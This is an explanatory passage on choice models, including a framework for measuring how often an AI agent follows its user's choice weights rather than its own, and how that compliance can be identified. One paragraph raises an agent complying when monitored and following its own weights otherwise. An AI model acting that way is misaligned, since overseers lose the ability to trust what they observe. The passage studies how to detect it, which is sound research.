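### Who decides which condition is best?

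Choosing a benchmark is a judgement about welfare. Suppose a shopper chooses b over a at odds of 5 to 4 when the displayed price leaves out b's tax, and a over b at the same odds when the price includes it. Her choices don't show which condition to trust. The analyst may think the full price informs her, while a sceptic may think the word "tax" annoys her so much that she turns down a good purchase. Assuming that the benchmark has no bias is the same kind of assumption as setting α to zero, applied to a different set of choices.

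That is true, but the new assumption is often easier to defend. A shopper has to pay the tax whether or not she notices it, so if she ignores it, she is wrong about a fact. The analyst can ask her what she expects to pay and see whether the displayed price makes her answer more accurate. He can also show her both choices and ask which one she stands by. If several reasonable benchmarks give the same ranking, he doesn't need to choose between them.

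This defence is weaker when the conditions contain the same information. People respond differently to a disease programme when its description gives the number of lives saved rather than the number lost, though both descriptions are equally accurate. With a default, it can be unclear whether the information is the same. Someone who accepts a vaccination appointment because it is already booked may be avoiding effort, or she may reasonably infer that doctors recommend the vaccine. In the second case, the group without a default had less information, so its choices are a poor standard for judging the other group's.

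## Choices that mix two sets of weights

Suppose the canteen customer lets an AI agent order her lunch. Its orders may reflect what she would have chosen, what the agent itself tends to choose, or some of each. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, describes such choices with the Luce Alignment Model. On each occasion the agent follows the person's choice weights, w, with probability k, and otherwise follows its own weights, v:

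p(x, A) = k × w(x)/w(A) + (1 − k) × v(x)/v(A),

where w(A) and v(A) are the total weights of the options in A. The weights v describe how the agent would choose if it acted for nobody. Suleymanov calls k the agent's compliance.

Compliance is separate from how similar the agent's weights are to the person's. Suleymanov calls this similarity "alignment", but it doesn't measure whether the agent's weights match what is good for her. An agent makes the same choices as the person if it always complies, however odd its own weights are, or if it never complies but happens to share her weights. The difference matters if compliance later falls. Suppose the person's utilities for a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1, and her weights are 4, 2 and 1. Choosing by her own weights gives her an expected utility of about 2.43. If the agent's weights are 1, 2 and 4, choosing by them gives her about 1.57, so every 10-point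 fall in compliance lowers her expected utility by about 0.09. If the agent shares her weights, a fall in compliance has no effect on it.

### Why the odds change

The table shows this example with compliance at 0.5.

| Available options | By her weights: a, b, c | By the agent's weights: a, b, c | Agent's actual choices: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 66.7%, 33.3%, – | 33.3%, 66.7%, – | 50%, 50%, – |
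| a, b and c | 57.1%, 28.6%, 14.3% | 14.3%, 28.6%, 57.1% | 35.7%, 28.6%, 35.7% |

The agent's odds of choosing a over b are 1 in the pair and 1.25 when c is available, so its choices violate IIA, although each set of weights satisfies it. The agent takes c more than half the time when it follows its own weights, but seldom when it follows hers. Her weights therefore account for two thirds of the remaining choices of a or b, compared with half in the pair, and because they favour a, the odds of a over b rise.

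Suleymanov proves that the odds of some pair must change in this way unless compliance is 0 or 1 or the two sets of weights are proportional. Checking for such changes can therefore detect partial disobedience, but it misses a single misaligned Luce rule and an agent that ignores its user completely. The odds never change in either case, because choices follow only one set of weights, which is v for the agent that ignores its user.

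It also needs about 1,600 choices from each menu for an 80% chance of detecting the change from 1 to 1.25 at the usual 5% significance level. Software can make that many choices, but few people would be willing to.

### When the analyst also sees the person's choices

In Suleymanov's first setting, a laboratory, the analyst observes both the agent's choices and the person's own, and can then recover everything in three steps.

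1. He finds her weights from her odds, as for any Luce rule. Here they are 4, 2 and 1.
2. He finds the compliance. If he subtracts k times her choice probabilities from the agent's, and k is right, the remainder comes only from the agent's own weights and must have the same odds in every menu. For a and b, this requires (1/2 − 2k/3)/(1/2 − k/3) = (5/14 − 4k/7)/(4/14 − 2k/7). Cross-multiplying leaves 6k = 3, so k is 0.5.
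3. He divides the remainder by 1 − k, which gives the agent's own choice probabilities. For the full menu they are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so its weights are 1, 2 and 4.

The terms in k² cancel in the second step because the person's odds are constant. Suleymanov can therefore write the answer as a ratio. With q for the person's choice probabilities, and S and T for two menus that contain both x and y,

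k = [p(x, S)p(y, T) − p(y, S)p(x, T)] / [p(x, S)q(y, T) − p(y, S)q(x, T) + q(x, S)p(y, T) − q(y, S)p(x, T)].

The numerator measures how far the agent's odds change between the menus. In the example, it is 1/28 and the denominator is 1/14. The formula doesn't work for every pair. The agent's odds of a over c are 1 in both menus, so for that pair it gives zero divided by zero.

The model can be tested because it predicts that every usable pair gives the same k and that the remainder in the second step is positive for every option. But the ratio is imprecise because it divides one small number by another. Even if the analyst knew the person's weights exactly, 1,000 choices by the agent from each of the two menus would leave a standard error of about 0.1 on the compliance.

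If the agent's choices match the person's in every menu, the analyst can't tell full compliance from identical weights. This is the case in which he would most like to know what happens if compliance slips. One way to tell the two apart is to change the principal. Suleymanov notes that the analyst can invent a person's choices for the experiment, and if the agent's own weights resemble one user's, they will not resemble those of an invented user with the opposite tastes.

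### When the analyst sees only the agent's choices

Outside the laboratory, the person may have delegated the whole decision, leaving no record of choices made on her own. The analyst then has to infer two Luce rules and a mixing probability from one set of choice probabilities.

Choices from pairs alone can't identify the two sets of weights. In the example, the agent picks 50–50 from every pair, and the same happens whenever its weights are proportional to the reciprocals of the person's and compliance is 0.5. (Suleymanov calls an agent with reciprocal weights "adversarial".) Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, use mixtures of this kind to show that different weights can produce 50–50 choices from every pair. They also prove that menus of two and three options are enough to identify the weights when the analyst knows that the mixture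 is equal.

Unequal mixtures are harder to identify from choices. In another of their examples, b, c and d always have a weight of 1, and one set of weights applies two thirds of the time. In the first version, the weight of a is 4/9 in that set and 64 in the other. In the second version, it is 4 in the more common set and 0 in the other. Both versions give identical choice probabilities for every menu of up to three options. (The zero is for convenience, and positive weights can produce the same result.) If the more common set is the person's, she likes a less than the other options in the first version and four times as much in the second. The menu of all four options separates the versions only narrowly, since a's share is 40.4% in the first and 38.1% in the second.

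Such coincidences are rare. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, proves that recovery fails only for a negligible set of weights, whatever the mixing probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, show that menus of three are enough for recovery when there are at least four options, and pairs are enough when there are at least five, again except for a negligible set. Mathematicians say that such results hold "generically", meaning that the exceptions take up no room among the possible weights, as a line takes up no area on a page. An analyst with a finite sample still has to worry about weights that lie close to the exceptions.

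Suleymanov adds a method for finding the weights that doesn't require knowing the mixing probability. Suppose the analyst guesses that one set gives b a weight r times a's. He calculates r × p(a, S) − p(b, S) for each menu S containing both. If r is right for w, the part of the choices that comes from w cancels out, and what is left is proportional to 1/v(S). Its reciprocal is proportional to v(S), the total of the other set's weights in the menu, and totals have to add up:

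v({a, b, c, d}) + v({a, b}) = v({a, b, c}) + v({a, b, d}).

This gives a cubic equation in r. Two of its solutions are the true ratios, one from each set of weights, and the third is usually spurious.

In Suleymanov's example the person's weights for a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the agent's are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and compliance is 0.75. The solutions for b are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. The analyst can discard 1.34 because any pair of solutions that includes it implies a compliance that doesn't fit the other options. He then sorts the remaining values into two sets by the same test. The ratio of 2 for b belongs with 4 for c and 5 for d, because together they imply one mixing probability. (The sorting fails when compliance is exactly 0.5, since both ways of sorting then imply the same number.)

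All this assumes that a mixture produced the choices, but odds that change with the menu don't prove that. Under the weighted linear model of salience, a single chooser who finds a and c equally good, and b worse but more salient, could also produce exactly these 50–50 pairs and the full-menu shares of 35.7% for a, 28.6% for b and 35.7% for c.

### Whose weights are they?

Even if both sets of weights are recovered perfectly, we can't tell which set is w and which is v. Swapping w and v and replacing k with 1 − k leaves the formula unchanged, so no amount of data on the agent can distinguish between the two readings of Suleymanov's example.

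| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person's weights for a, b, c, d | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 2, 1 |
| Agent's weights for a, b, c, d | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Compliance | 75% | 25% |
| Option the person chooses most | d | a |

The analyst learns how much the two sets disagree, which is what Suleymanov set out to measure. This is not enough to judge the person's welfare, because a developer who made the agent always use the weights 1, 2, 4 and 5 would make it fully obedient on the first reading and fully disobedient on the second.

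A little outside evidence works better than assuming that the agent complies more often than not, since a worried user would want him to check that assumption. If he watches the person choose between a and d three times, the option she chooses more often will indicate the right reading about 93% of the time.

The agent's own weights, measured in the laboratory, could also be used to label the two sets, provided that the agent behaves the same way in the laboratory and in use. Suleymanov raises the possibility that an agent complies when it is monitored and follows its own weights otherwise, and suggests comparing compliance in the two settings to find out. The missing labels make this comparison ambiguous too. If compliance is 90% in the laboratory and either 80% or 20% in use, the agent may be complying slightly less often in use or ignoring its user most of the time.

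### Influence between people

People also mix their own weights with someone else's. Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu (2023), in *Behavioral Influence*, model two people who each adjust to what the other does. Each person's weights add up to 1 over all the options, and person 1's weight for x in menu A becomes

w₁(x) + s₁ × p₂(x, A),

where s₁ is the strength of person 2's influence and p₂(x, A) is how often person 2 chooses x. Person 2 adjusts to person 1 in the same way.

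In an example from Chambers and colleagues, Dan and Bob choose between two news sites. Dan reads the BBC 71% of the time and the Daily Mail 29%, and Bob reads them 78% and 22% of the time, so both appear to prefer the BBC. When a third site, the Conversation, opens, Dan's shares become 60% for the BBC, 26% for the Mail and 14% for the Conversation, so his odds between the first two change. From this and the matching change in Bob's choices, the researchers infer that Dan's own weights are 0.6 for the Mail, 0.3 for the Conversation and 0.1 for the BBC. He reads the BBC mostly because Bob does, and Bob's influence on him has a strength of 5.

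Dan's choices, like those of Suleymanov's agent, are a mixture of two Luce rules, but Dan's mixing probability depends on the menu. His own weights account for about 29% of his choices from three sites and 23% from two, whereas Suleymanov's agent complies equally often in every menu. The analyst can tell which weights belong to which person because he sees both people's choices and knows whose are whose. He can recover both sets of weights as long as the two people don't behave identically, even though he never sees either choose alone.

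That result assumes exact probabilities. In the example, the Chambers and colleagues formula for Dan estimates s₁/(1 + s₁), which must be below 1. The exact probabilities give 5/6, but rounding them to two decimal places gives about 5.6, which is impossible. With the weights Chambers and colleagues report, Dan's odds of choosing the BBC over the Mail change only from about 2.39 to 2.33, and detecting that reliably would take over 100,000 choices from each menu.

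Changing the influence directly is a more promising approach. Ye (2026), in *Aspiration-Weighted Influence*, studies a person who follows someone with a larger menu, such as a home cook watching a chef. Suppose first that the cook can get everything the chef uses. If the chef's use of an ingredient rises from 20% to 60% and the cook's rises from 40% to 50%, the chef accounts for a quarter of her choices, and without that influence she would use the ingredient about 47% of the time. The analyst doesn't need to change her menu, because he can observe changes in the chef's choices. In Ye's model, influence weakens when the chef uses things the cook can't get. If those make up half of what she sees, the chef's share of her choices falls from 25% to about 14%.

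### Obeying the weights and serving the person

Suleymanov treats the person's Luce weights as her utility, so any ranking bias in the weights carries over into the model. Suppose the person with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 and weights of 2, 5 and 1 has an agent whose own weights are 5, 2 and 1. An analyst using the model would recover all the weights correctly and conclude that the agent's preferences differ from hers. But her expected utility is 2.5 when the agent follows its own weights and 2.125 when it follows hers. At 50% compliance it is about 2.31, and making the agent fully obedient would lower it by about 0.19. An agent with weights of 2, 5 and 1 would count as perfectly aligned, although it would choose b most of the time and a is better for her.

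The peer-influence model has the same gap. Dan's own weights favour the Mail, but if he copies Bob because Bob knows more about the news, his choices may be better for him than those he would make alone.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's past choices guided an AI agent better than their written instructions did, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Those whose choices departed furthest from expected utility theory seemed to gain most. Some of those departures may be real preferences that are hard to describe and others may be mistakes, but an agent guided by past choices learns both. If success means matching what the person would have chosen, an agent that has learned her habit of taking b will score well even though b is her second-best lunch.
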